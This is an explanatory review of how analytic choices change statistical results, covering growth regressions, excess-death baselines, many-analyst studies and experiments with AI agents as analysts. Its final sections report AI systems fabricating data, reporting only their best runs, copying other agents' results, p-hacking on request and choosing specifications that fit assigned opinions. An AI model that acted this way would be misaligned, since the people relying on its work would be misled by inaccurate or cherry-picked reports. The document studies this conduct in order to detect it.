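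The simulation is good evidence that neither standard directly measures whether an effect is real. But it favours methods that search for the right model, because the right model was among those available, whereas real growth data may omit an important cause. A single final regression also does not show how the results would differ under other defensible choices.

#### Changing the years

Sala-i-Martin ran millions of regressions with different control variables, all on growth from 1960 to 1992. Bruns and Ioannidis (2020), in *Determinants of economic growth*, also varied the years. They collected data on 63 countries between 1960 and 2010, with 37 explanatory variables. Every model included five of these, initial income and four indicators for world regions. Each of the other 32 could be included or left out, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible models for each period.

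Bruns and Ioannidis used Bayesian model averaging, which assigns each model a probability based on its fit to the data and on assumptions made beforehand. A variable's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of the models that include it. For example, if three models have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first and third include fertility, fertility's inclusion probability is 70%. Before seeing the data, Bruns and Ioannidis expected seven of the 32 optional variables to belong in the model, so they treated a variable as relevant if its inclusion probability exceeded 7/32, or about 22%.

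| Variable | 1960–1995 | 1965–2000 | 1970–2005 | 1975–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 7% | 42% | 82% |
| Higher education | 6% | 9% | 50% | 63% |
| Investment share | 3% | 4% | 16% | 46% |
| Fertility | 13% | 8% | 9% | 42% |
| No access to the sea | 33% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Number of relevant variables | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

An economist using the first period would conclude that hardly anything except being landlocked explains growth, while one using the last would find nine possible explanations, even though the two periods share 20 of their 35 years. The result for investment is particularly hard to reconcile with Levine and Renelt's conclusion, because investment's estimated association with growth fell and became negative as its inclusion probability rose. However, Levine and Renelt measured investment as its average over the whole period, which fast growth can itself raise,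 while Bruns and Ioannidis measured it over the first four years.

Results are even less stable over shorter periods. With 20-year windows, the inclusion probability of fertility was 13% for 1970–1990, 72% for 1975–1995 and 98% for 1980–2000, then 46% for 1990–2010. The probability for investment fell from 40% to 8% when the window moved from 1985–2005 to 1990–2010. All of these are standard calculations, and readers of a paper that reported only one window would not see the results for the others.

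Chance could produce some of this instability. Earlier researchers had found that minor revisions to national income figures could change which variables looked important. Bruns and Ioannidis chose settings to reduce this sensitivity, and they give two reasons to think that the causes of growth really changed. The first is that variable rankings were more similar for periods that overlapped more. Among the 35-year periods, rank correlations were between .51 and .66 for neighbouring periods and .42 for the first and last. This is weak evidence, because overlapping periods also share errors, so chance would produce a similar pattern.

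Their other reason is more persuasive. Land area's inclusion probability also rose, from 4% to 29%. Better data in later years might make some variables look more important, but is unlikely to explain this rise, because land area was presumably measured just as well in 1960. They think growth in the 1960s may have been unusually chaotic because of decolonisation and the Cold War.

If the causes did change, each period defines a different estimand, so the periods are not alternative ways to estimate the same quantity. An economist who asks what explained growth after 1975 can defend using only the last window, just as the manager in the sales example can defend measuring the North's recovery from 2020. But it would be wrong to present the answer as a general law of growth.

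None of these reanalyses shows which economists selected their results. Bruns and Ioannidis cite evidence about the profession as a whole, including a 2016 study of the leading economics journals by Brodeur and colleagues. The study found too few p-values just above the conventional thresholds and too many just below .05, as one would expect if some authors kept searching until their results became significant. This pattern suggests that selection is common enough to notice across thousands of results, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular p-value of .04 was selected.

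### Baselines: deaths during the pandemic

Excess deaths are the difference between the number of deaths and the number expected in normal conditions. Suppose a country accurately records 104,000 deaths. If the baseline implies 100,000 expected deaths, the excess is 4%. If another baseline implies 110,000, the same count is a deficit of 5.5%.

Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, calculated excess deaths for 33 high-income countries in 2020 and 2021 combined. As baselines, they used all 66 runs of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019, from single years to the full eleven. For each baseline, they averaged the death rate in each of five age groups and applied these averages to the country's population in 2020 and 2021. This keeps population ageing from being counted as excess deaths, to the extent that the five groups capture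 it.

| Country | Lowest | Average | Highest | Average favouring recent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 17.7 |
| Germany | −4.3 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Sweden | −12.4 | −6.7 | 4.2 | −0.7 |
| South Korea | −24.7 | −13.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 |

*Excess deaths in 2020–2021, as a percentage of expected deaths. In the last column, each year counts half as much as the year after it.*

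Depending on the baseline, a commentator could truthfully report that Sweden had 4.2% more deaths than expected or 12.4% fewer. In 21 of the 33 countries, some baselines give an excess and others a deficit. All 66 baselines give an excess in six countries, including the United States and Poland, and a deficit in another six, including South Korea and Norway.

The estimates vary mainly because death rates had been falling. A baseline from around 2009 implies more expected deaths, and so a smaller excess, than one from just before the pandemic. Between 2009–2010 and 2018–2019, mortality fell by only 2.6 percentage points in the United States, where the estimates span 4.3 points. In South Korea it fell by 23.3 points, and the estimates span 23.5.

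#### Why no baseline is correct

Nobody can observe how many people would have died in 2020 without a pandemic, so every baseline is a prediction. Analysts commonly use the previous three or five years, which are more relevant than 2009. But averaging past years assumes that death rates would have stopped falling, and an unusually bad flu season in one of those years makes the expected number too high.

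An analyst could instead extend the downward trend. Levitt and colleagues object that this assumes progress would have continued, so a country could appear to have excess deaths only because it improved less than predicted. They think further progress may be harder in ageing societies and in countries where life expectancy is already high. Both assumptions are defensible, and no one can tell from the deaths in 2020 which is right.

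The 66 baselines do not cover this disagreement, because all of them are averages of past years. Levitt and colleagues deliberately left out trends to avoid imposing a pattern on the data. But if a country's death rates would have kept falling, even the most recent baseline would be too high, and the whole range of excess death estimates would be too low. The range for Sweden therefore shows how much the choice of reference years matters, but the true figure may lie outside it.

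The average of the 66 results is not a best estimate either, because it gives more weight to years in the middle of the period. The year 2014 is part of 36 baselines, while 2019 is part of only 11. On average, the 66 baselines give estimates 4.6 percentage points lower than the 2017–2019 baseline that Levitt and colleagues had used in an earlier paper. They acknowledge that the equally weighted averages may be misleading as absolute figures, so they also calculated averages that favour recent years.

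#### What stays the same

Comparisons between countries are more stable than the figures for any one country, because an older baseline lowers the estimates almost everywhere. The United States ranked first for excess deaths with 50 of the 66 baselines, second with 15 and fourth with one. South Korea ranked last with 59 baselines. Levitt and colleagues conclude that comparing countries is more informative than the estimate for a single country, though they advise against giving small differences much weight.

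Even the ranks depend somewhat on the baselines. Baselines that average past years favour countries where mortality was falling fastest, because improvements before the pandemic lower their apparent excess. With the weighting that emphasises recent years, New Zealand has the lowest average, at −6.1%, and South Korea has the second lowest. The United States is near the top either way, just behind Poland in the weighted averages.

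Someone comparing Belgium and Slovakia could also make either country look better by choosing the year. Averaged over the baselines, Belgium had 7.5% more deaths than expected in 2020 and 5.5% fewer in 2021, while Slovakia had 0.4% fewer in 2020 and 19.9% more in 2021.

Levitt and colleagues also tried periods of three and four years, partly to see whether the pandemic had mostly killed people who would soon have died anyway. They argue that an excess which shrinks over a longer period suggests it did. However, they lengthened the period by adding 2018 and 2019, and adding two pre-pandemic years to two pandemic years roughly halves the average excess regardless of who died. The American figure fell from 16.7% to 7.8% this way, so the drop is weak evidence of how long the victims would otherwise have lived.

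Selection is easier to check here than in the growth literature, provided that estimates are published with their reference years, because readers can then see where the chosen baseline falls among the 66. If a government switched from its usual baseline to one that gave a lower figure, readers would have reason to ask why. A statistical agency that had used the previous five years as its baseline since long before the pandemic could not have chosen it to suit the deaths of 2020, even if its estimate was near one end of the range.

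## Studies in which many teams analyse the same data

In each of these reanalyses, one team wrote the list of alternatives. Levitt and colleagues, for example, left out baselines that extrapolate past trends, but another team might have included them. In a many-analyst study, the organisers instead give independent teams the same data and question, and each team runs the analysis it thinks best.

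The idea dates back to at least 1857, when the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to translate the same Assyrian inscription separately. The translations matched almost perfectly, which suggested that the scholars had deciphered the language correctly. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and a modern one in which the results disagreed. Two articles in the journal *Surgery* used the same data set to ask whether surgeons cause fewer infections if they remove an appendix in a retrieval bag. One found a reduction and the other did not, because they included different patients, measured the outcome differently and controlled for different variables. A second analyst was enough to show that the conclusion was not robust, but measuring how much results vary requires many more analysts.

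The organisers of the best-known many-analyst studies made the analysts coauthors, so nobody needed a striking result to get published. The spread of results is therefore a rough guide to how much analysts differ when they have little reason to cherry-pick.

### Referees and red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. They expressed each team's result as an odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the two probabilities when an event is as rare as a red card. The median was 1.31, meaning that dark-skinned players were about 31% more likely to get a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 (slightly less likely) to 2.93 (almost three times as likely). Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for dark-skinned players, and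 nine found no significant difference.

The 29 analyses used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and peer ratings of their analyses did not readily explain the differences in results. Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among experts with honest intentions.

The 29 teams used the same data, as the hurricane specifications did, so the count of 20 out of 29 should not be read as if each team provided independent evidence. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) makes this objection to researchers who have pooled teams' estimates by standard meta-analysis, which is designed for studies with separate samples.

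### Nonstandard errors

Standard errors reflect variation from sample to sample. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) measured how much estimates vary when different teams analyse the same sample. They defined the nonstandard error as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the width of the middle half. They preferred this to the standard deviation, which a few extreme estimates can inflate. If a quarter of teams report less than 1% and a quarter report more than 4%, the nonstandard error is 3 percentage points.

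"Nonstandard Errors" (Menkveld et al., 2024) reports the results of 164 finance teams that tested six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of European shares. The first hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed. Each team had to choose a measure of efficiency and estimate its average yearly change. The median estimate was −1.1%, and the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, which the paper calls the nonstandard error, was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which for a normal distribution implies an interquartile range of 1.35 × 2.5, or 3.4 points. The choice of analyst therefore produced about twice as much spread as sampling did on this hypothesis, and a paper by any one team would have reported only the uncertainty from sampling.

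Unlike Silberzahn and colleagues, Menkveld and colleagues found that results varied less among higher-quality papers. Nonstandard errors were 33% smaller for papers that peer evaluators rated one standard deviation higher, and 25% smaller for papers whose results were one standard deviation more reproducible. Feedback from the evaluators also brought the estimates closer together. The teams' credentials made little difference to the nonstandard error, although better-qualified teams produced fewer extreme values. Participants underestimated how much their results would differ.

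Menkveld and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 27 years of work, so human analysts will study few research questions this way.

### Immigration and support for social policies

Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, tried to find out which analytic choices make results differ. They asked 73 teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The data came from a long-running international survey that asks six questions about what governments should provide, and covered 31 countries in up to five years between 1985 and 2016. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis and submitted a plan before running it.

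Seventy-one teams produced a total of 1,253 estimates. A little over half were not significant, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams' verdicts differed too. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in all: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. (The article gives the 23 as 28.5% of the total, but they are 25.8%.)

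#### How much the recorded choices explain

Breznau and colleagues went through every submitted model and identified 166 decisions, including a few characteristics of the teams themselves. No two models were identical. They used regression to predict the estimates from the 107 decisions shared by at least three teams. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance and researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. In total, 95.2% remained unexplained.

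An estimate follows mechanically from the data and the code, so a complete record of the choices would explain all of the variance. One reason the regression explained so little is that it left out the 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made. Another is that choices can matter in combination. Suppose an analyst makes two choices, each between options A and B, and the result is 1 if the two picks match and −1 if they differ. Neither choice predicts the result by itself, but together they determine it. Breznau and colleagues did test pairs of choices, but with so few teams they could include only a handful at a time. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that in a later simulation based on the same experiment, combinations of several choices explained much of the variation.

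Breznau and colleagues also simulated a multiverse of 2,304 models and found that 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in its results. The listed decisions determine every estimate in a simulated multiverse, so this kind of regression leaves most of the variance unexplained even when nothing is hidden. That makes 16% a better benchmark than 100% for the share of variance explained in the real teams' results. The real teams' share is still almost 12 percentage points lower, but it would be wrong to conclude that hidden choices caused 95% of the disagreement.

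#### What a single list can miss

A specification curve runs every combination of the choices its author lists, but it can't vary a choice the author never thought of. Breznau and colleagues argue that many decisions are so small that researchers don't notice making them. Of the 166 decisions they recorded, 59 occurred in only one or two teams, so any one team's list would probably have omitted many of these. The study does not show how far these rare decisions moved the estimates.

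Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, distinguish a multiverse that an investigator specifies in advance from an empirical one, made up of the points where actual analyses diverge. They warn that a fixed list can understate uncertainty by leaving out real choices. AI analysts can also leave out real choices. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), of the 55 published findings that alternative analyses seriously affected, 41 were flagged by only one AI analyst.

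An empirical multiverse also omits defensible combinations of choices that no team preferred. The obvious remedy is to have independent analysts identify the choices, then run all the combinations in a specification curve.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

Auspurg and her fellow sociologist Josef Brüderl think many-analyst studies exaggerate the problem. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had written in 2015 that "taking any single analysis seriously could be a mistake". In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data and attributed the variation in results to a vague research question, which led teams to estimate different quantities. Teams could take it to mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether a referee would punish a dark-skinned player more harshly for the same foul.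 Only the second version requires controls such as the player's position. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined the estimand precisely and chose controls by causal reasoning, the results stayed within a narrow range.

The finance study fits this explanation, because its teams agreed more closely on hypotheses that left them less to decide, such as whether a market share had changed, than on market efficiency, which has no single definition. Breznau and colleagues also call for clearer concepts and hypotheses, and see the 12 verdicts of "not testable" as a reminder of why clarity matters.

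One answer to the criticism is that real research questions are vague too. Breznau and colleagues chose the immigration hypothesis partly because it is influential and typical of social research, where central concepts can be interpreted in several ways. A second answer is that a precise estimand does not eliminate the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given a pre-specified estimand still produced widely different results.

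Auspurg and Brüderl's argument is a good reason not to read the range from 0.89 to 2.93 as disagreement about a single quantity. But it is less reassuring to an auditor looking for selection. If a paper's question is vague, its author can choose the interpretation after seeing the results, and so pick from the whole range.

### Whether researchers' views shape their results

Before the teams in the immigration study saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to sort the 71 teams into three groups. They counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing the laws, and as anti-immigration if at least one member favoured making them tougher.

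| Team's view | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average peer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

*A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social policies. Peer ratings are in standardised units.*

The raw gap between the two camps is 0.033. Adjusting for team size, experience, statistical skill and academic discipline increases it to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, p = .008). The size of the effect in everyday terms is unclear, because Borjas and Breznau read 0.01 as a one-point rise in the percentage of people who support social programmes for each one-point rise in the percentage of immigrants in the population, but the 2022 article describes the same estimates as standardised. The adjusted gap is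 large relative to the other estimates, equal to the distance from the 16th percentile to the 63rd.

The 2022 article had found that researchers' views hardly affected their results. Borjas and Breznau explain that its regression also controlled for the teams' analytic choices, which are mediators if views affect results through those choices.

#### How the gap arose

Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five choices: whether to combine the survey questions into one measure, whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow, whether to model variation between countries and years separately, whether to use all the countries, and whether to include the 2016 survey. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices, and Borjas and Breznau scored each by the average estimate from the models that used it. The camps' scores differed by 0.058, which is 68% of the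 0.085 gap. Another way of measuring the teams' views gives 54%.

These percentages are probably too high. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, some combinations must have had very few users. If only one team used a combination, its score is that team's own average, so the five choices appear to explain the team's result completely, even if something else produced it.

Even a real gap would not prove selective reporting. A team might have tried several designs and reported the one it liked. But people with different views might also have read different literature and sincerely preferred different designs from the start, and the teams did submit plans in advance, though they could change them. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find an appealing result, which would be selective reporting even if they did it unknowingly. They acknowledge that the data can't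 settle this, because nobody recorded which specifications the teams discarded.

AI agents leave such records. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that agents with assigned views reproduced 72% of the human gap, and that 13.5% of the human results had an m-value (a measure of how unusual a result is among plausible analyses) below .05.

#### The dispute over the gap

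Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but argue that the gap depends on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. This can happen when a regression has a separate indicator for each type of team and one type contains only one team. The indicator absorbs that team's average result, so the team contributes nothing to the comparison between camps. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the gap was no longer significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they constructed and weighted the estimates as in the 2022 article.

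In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the comment requires a correction. They add that their original article already acknowledged the limits of a small, secondary data set.

Both sides ran specification curves. Borjas and Breznau combined their own regression options into 883 models and found an effect of researchers' views with p < .10 in 88.2% of them. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* describes 84 models run by Auspurg and Brüderl. The effect was significant in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Each team's curve supports its own position because each team chose which models to include, as with teenagers and screens.

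The experiment is at most weak evidence that researchers' politics shaped their results. The result disappears when four of the 71 teams are coded differently, so it is not robust, whether or not the coding was an error. The large gap also appears only after adjusting for discipline, and the anti-immigration group has nine teams.

### A hundred published studies

SCORE, a large American programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research, sampled published studies for reanalysis. This avoids a possible objection to many-analyst studies, that their organisers pick questions on which analysts are likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) reports the results. The researchers drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018 and chose one claim from each. At least five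 analysts reanalysed the original data for each claim, and 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses in total.

To compare results, they converted them to Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations.

| Agreement with the original study | Share of reanalyses | Share of studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
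| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

Nearly all the remaining conclusions were that there was no effect or that the evidence was inconclusive. Only 2% of reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original conclusion, all five would agree in about 22% of studies. In fact all five agreed in 34%, which suggests that some findings are much more robust than others. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments but in fewer than a third of the observational studies, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to agree with the original conclusion.

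The reanalyses also tended to give smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. Selective reporting by the original authors would produce this pattern, but so would journals that prefer significant results. Even if every author had fixed the analysis in advance, these journals would publish more of the studies that happened to find a large effect. Aczel and colleagues add that the reanalysts may have been biased towards smaller effects. The analysts had the original papers, so they may have stayed close to the published method or tried to find something new. The sample also excludes studies whose data were unavailable or whose results the SCORE team tried and failed to reproduce, so the wider literature could be less robust.

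A second large project found less shrinkage. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) checked 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible, meaning that the researchers could obtain the published results again. In robustness checks, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. The results may differ from SCORE's because of the journals, or because robustness checks usually modify the published analysis, whereas SCORE's analysts designed their own. More experienced teams reported less robustness.

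## Experiments with AI analysts

When the analysts are AI agents, software can easily log every model they fit, including those missing from their reports, which provides the records that Borjas and Breznau lacked. The experimenter also writes the instructions, and so knows which agents were pushed towards a particular answer. Two agents can receive the same data, question and software and differ only in a paragraph of instructions.

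The experiments so far have used models from 2025 and early 2026, mostly Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

### The same request, several answers

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) measured how much the answers vary when nobody pushes the model. They gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task suited to a junior analyst, using 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The model had to combine the files, find people whom a department had reappointed to the same position, calculate each department's reappointment rate for each year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander varied the model, the prompt format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They ran each of the 48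 combinations ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

The prompt specified the regression, but the estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign. Some runs with identical settings disagreed, even at a temperature of zero, where a model should nearly always produce its most likely output. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mainly to data preparation. Some runs left out files or read the years differently. Some sorted tied records in a different order, and this changed which appointment counted as a person's first. Others treated missing department names differently, so they ran the regression on a different sample.

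Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had. A few produced an estimate more than two standard errors from zero, which many analysts would call significant. The models wrote their code in one go, and an agent that could inspect its intermediate results might have avoided some of the differences.

Few people would think to include the order of tied records in a specification curve. The variation between runs also lets a user cherry-pick easily by sending the same prompt again until the answer looks good. If 5% of runs give a significant result, the chance of getting at least one in 20 runs is 64%. The log of the chosen run would show a single, straightforward analysis, so logging reveals this selection only if somebody keeps all 20 logs.

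Some AI systems cherry-pick results without a user's help. According to Library Learning Space, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues tested two systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. Both made up data and reported only the best of several runs of an experiment.

### How 150 agents split

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance study of Menkveld and colleagues with 150 AI agents. They first reported the experiment in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (March 2026), and their later paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), uses it as the pilot for a method of auditing published work. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs, with 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each tested six hypotheses about trading from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American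 shares. Gao and Xiao kept each agent in its own container because, in trial runs without containers, some agents had found and copied others' results. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

None of these agents had instructions to favour a result, but their estimates of the yearly change still varied:

| What the agents measured | Median, % per year | Interquartile range, points | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
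|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithm or plain value | 88% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithm or plain value | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
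| Realised spread (what a dealer keeps after the price moves) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Nearly all the disagreement about trading volume comes from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Those that used dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a median fall of 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, so the lower quartile falls among them and the upper quartile among the agents that used dollars. The interquartile range of 10.7 points is therefore the distance between the two groups. Within each group, the range was at most 0.25 points.

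This looks more like two different questions than two ways of answering the same one, as Auspurg and Brüderl argued about the red-card study. Market efficiency is harder to classify. Among agents that measured it by autocorrelation (how well one price movement predicts the next), those that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. For three of the six hypotheses, no single choice explained more than about a fifth of the variance.

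An auditor who compared a reported result with these agents' estimates would need to know which models had produced them, because the spread depends on the models and no natural mix of them would give the right one. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio, another standard measure. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 models. All but one of those measured trading volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Anyone who had used only Codex would have concluded that analysts hardly disagree about trading volume and that a rise of 6% was very unusual.

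The agents also missed methods that people use. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend by ordinary regression, but 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next. This may be partly because the instructions asked for an average yearly change in a way that suggests a trend. However, *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) also found that AI models concentrate on a narrow set of analyses when they repeat the 164 human teams' task. A set of specifications drawn only from such agents could make an ordinary human analysis look unusual.

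#### Agreement by imitation

In the human study, feedback from peer evaluators brought the estimates closer together. Gao and Xiao gave each AI agent written reviews by other agents and let it revise its work. Afterwards, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed on any hypothesis, because about as many agents moved away from the median as towards it.

They then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports. This did produce agreement on some hypotheses. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason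 for switching in both directions and conclude that the agents were mostly copying. Agreement among agents that have seen one another's work is therefore poor evidence that a result is robust.

### Instructions to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu pushed some of their agents on purpose. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, they used three data sets, each with one hypothesis and a precise estimand:

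- The red-card data from Silberzahn and colleagues, with the same hypothesis.
- A randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, to test whether the tools make tasks take longer.
- A long-running survey of American voters, to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely.

The analysts were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Each agent received one of five sets of instructions. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as implausible, and the third described it as plausible. The fourth asked the agent to search for support using conventional methods, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. Combining the data sets, models and instructions gives 60 conditions, across which Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses. An AI auditor approved 3,303 of these analyses,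 or 67%.

Agents encouraged to p-hack produced a much higher share of analyses that supported the hypothesis than agents given sceptical instructions. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming, and the share rose for all four models. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. For red cards and programming, the p-values from agents given either description were almost indistinguishable from those with neutral instructions.

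Bertran and colleagues added the descriptions to the neutral instructions, but replaced those instructions when they asked for a search. The new instructions also changed what counted as a good analysis, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the detailed guidance. It does show that somebody who asks for a particular result will often get it.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues asked the same question in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, a Stanford technical report from February 2026. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of the two studies, explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates, whereas standard prompts or a hint about the desired direction caused only small shifts. Asher and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) separates factual sycophancy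 in statistical analysis from sycophancy of tone. A specification curve could help detect factual sycophancy by showing that the reported number is unusual, but it would not detect an overly enthusiastic description of an ordinary number.

In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the choices the team left unstated made little difference. But the published red-card findings are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, and in early runs some agents recalled them instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues added the other two data sets partly because the results from those were less likely to be familiar to the models.

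### Opinions without instructions to search

Miao and colleagues gave their agents an opinion but did not tell them to look for any particular result. They chose four questions that have divided researchers: whether immigration affects support for social programmes, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They wrote a short paragraph for each side of each question, such as the views of a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously.

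Miao and colleagues ran 160 agents, 20 for each side of each question, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten specifications per round with the results of all earlier rounds in view. It then chose one of the 100 specifications as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

On all four questions, the two sides' results differed in the direction of their assigned views. The 72% figure comes from the immigration question, where their estimates differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 among the human teams in the study by Breznau and colleagues. The gap was similar with Codex and GPT-5.4, and when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so vague questions don't fully explain it.

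The 72% figure makes the comparison with people look more precise than it is. Borjas and Breznau had sorted the human teams by their views on immigration law, but Miao and colleagues sorted them by how strongly they believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social programmes. A researcher can believe that hypothesis without wanting tougher laws. Auspurg and Brüderl also dispute that politics produced any gap among the human teams. The strength of the evidence also differed far more among agents than among people. The estimates' average distance from zero, measured in standard errors, differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by 0.6 between the two groups of people, so a model that plays an opinionated scientist may exaggerate what such a scientist would do.

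Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with people's attitudes. The two sides still differed by 0.008, a result that doesn't depend on the human comparison. With so few combinations, some specifications will show an association by chance, and each side tended to report the ones that suited it.

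#### Where the gap came from

In the logs, the two sides had almost the same average results on every question in the first round. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents tried different specifications. It grew again at the end, because agents usually reported a specification that favoured their assigned view more than the average of their last ten. Both the exploration and the final selection contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

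In one example, two agents fitted nearly the same simple regression and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for social programmes. The agent with anti-immigration views recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The agent with pro-immigration views attributed it to other differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Such adjustment is standard practice, but the second agent decided to do it in response to an unwelcome estimate, which is the process Gelman and Loken described.

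Agents with pro-immigration views were also more likely to measure immigration by yearly flows of migrants, which tended to give positive estimates, and less likely to use immigrants' share of the population, which tended to give negative ones. An auditor who looked only for a suspicious choice at the end would miss this, because by then the agent had already searched among specifications that tended to favour its view.

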